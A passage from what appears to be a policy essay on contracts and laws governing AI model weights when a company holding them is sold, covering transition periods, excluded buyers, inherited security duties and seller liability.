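A hospital that relied on the model could lose service on the day the sale closed. Moving the weights in a hurry can also be dangerous, because engineers may copy them to a temporary system with weaker security or forget to delete old backups. A buyer might also refuse to rescue a failing custodian if all its best customers were about to leave.

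As an invented example, suppose a hurried move carries a 2.5 per cent chance of theft and a planned one carries 0.5 per cent. If the new owner raises the yearly risk of theft at the old site to 3 per cent, staying for 90 days to plan the move adds about 0.7 percentage points, for a total of about 1.2 per cent, so the developer should not rush. If the yearly risk rises to 20 per cent, the total is about 5.4 per cent, and the developer should leave at once. The two options are about equally risky when the yearly risk is 8 per cent.

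The best default is to let existing service continue under the freeze for up to 90 days after closing, then end it unless the developer has approved the buyer in writing. That way, the developer could not accept a new owner merely by failing to object. OpenAI extended Cursor's access in November without setting a new deadline. That was tolerable because OpenAI could switch the service off, but an extension for a company holding weights should always have a deadline.

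In the original contract, the developer should name the kinds of buyers it rules out, such as those under sanctions or controlled by a hostile government. The custodian would then know before negotiating a sale that such a buyer could not keep the weights. If one of these buyers acquires the custodian and could read the weights, termination should be immediate.

Custodians will object that this gives developers too much power over the sale of a custodian. A developer could threaten to leave unless the custodian lowered its fees, and the buyer would not know how much business it was acquiring. The 30-day deadline for a decision reduces that uncertainty. The contract could also require the developer to give a security reason for refusing, and to keep paying its usual fees until it leaves. It should not require the developer to prove that the buyer will misuse the weights, because the buyer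 could have copied them before any proof existed.

### What the successor should inherit

A company that takes over a custodian should inherit its duties immediately. It has to keep the weights secure, preserve the logs, report incidents and finish any deletion the old owner promised. If the old owner agreed to destroy a backup by Friday and the sale closes on Wednesday, the new owner has to destroy it by Friday.

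The developer gave permission to use the weights to a company whose owners it had checked, so the buyer should need new approval before it runs the model for its own purposes, sees decrypted weights, retrains them, brings in another subcustodian or receives the next model. During the 90 days, the buyer should only keep the current service running for existing customers.

A company that buys a developer or its weights should also take over the developer's safety promises. It should receive the list of copies, the test results and the records of past incidents, and keep any outside evaluators in place. A buyer that cannot obtain the list should assume that some copies are missing and either lower its offer or refuse to buy.

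Lawmakers should put these duties on whoever controls the weights, as well as whoever trained the model. New York could restore the transfer clause it dropped, but without the condition that the seller keep no rights. The rule should exclude weights that a developer has lawfully published, since millions of people can download those. The seller should remain liable for any copy it keeps and for thefts caused by its own poor security, including thefts discovered after the sale.
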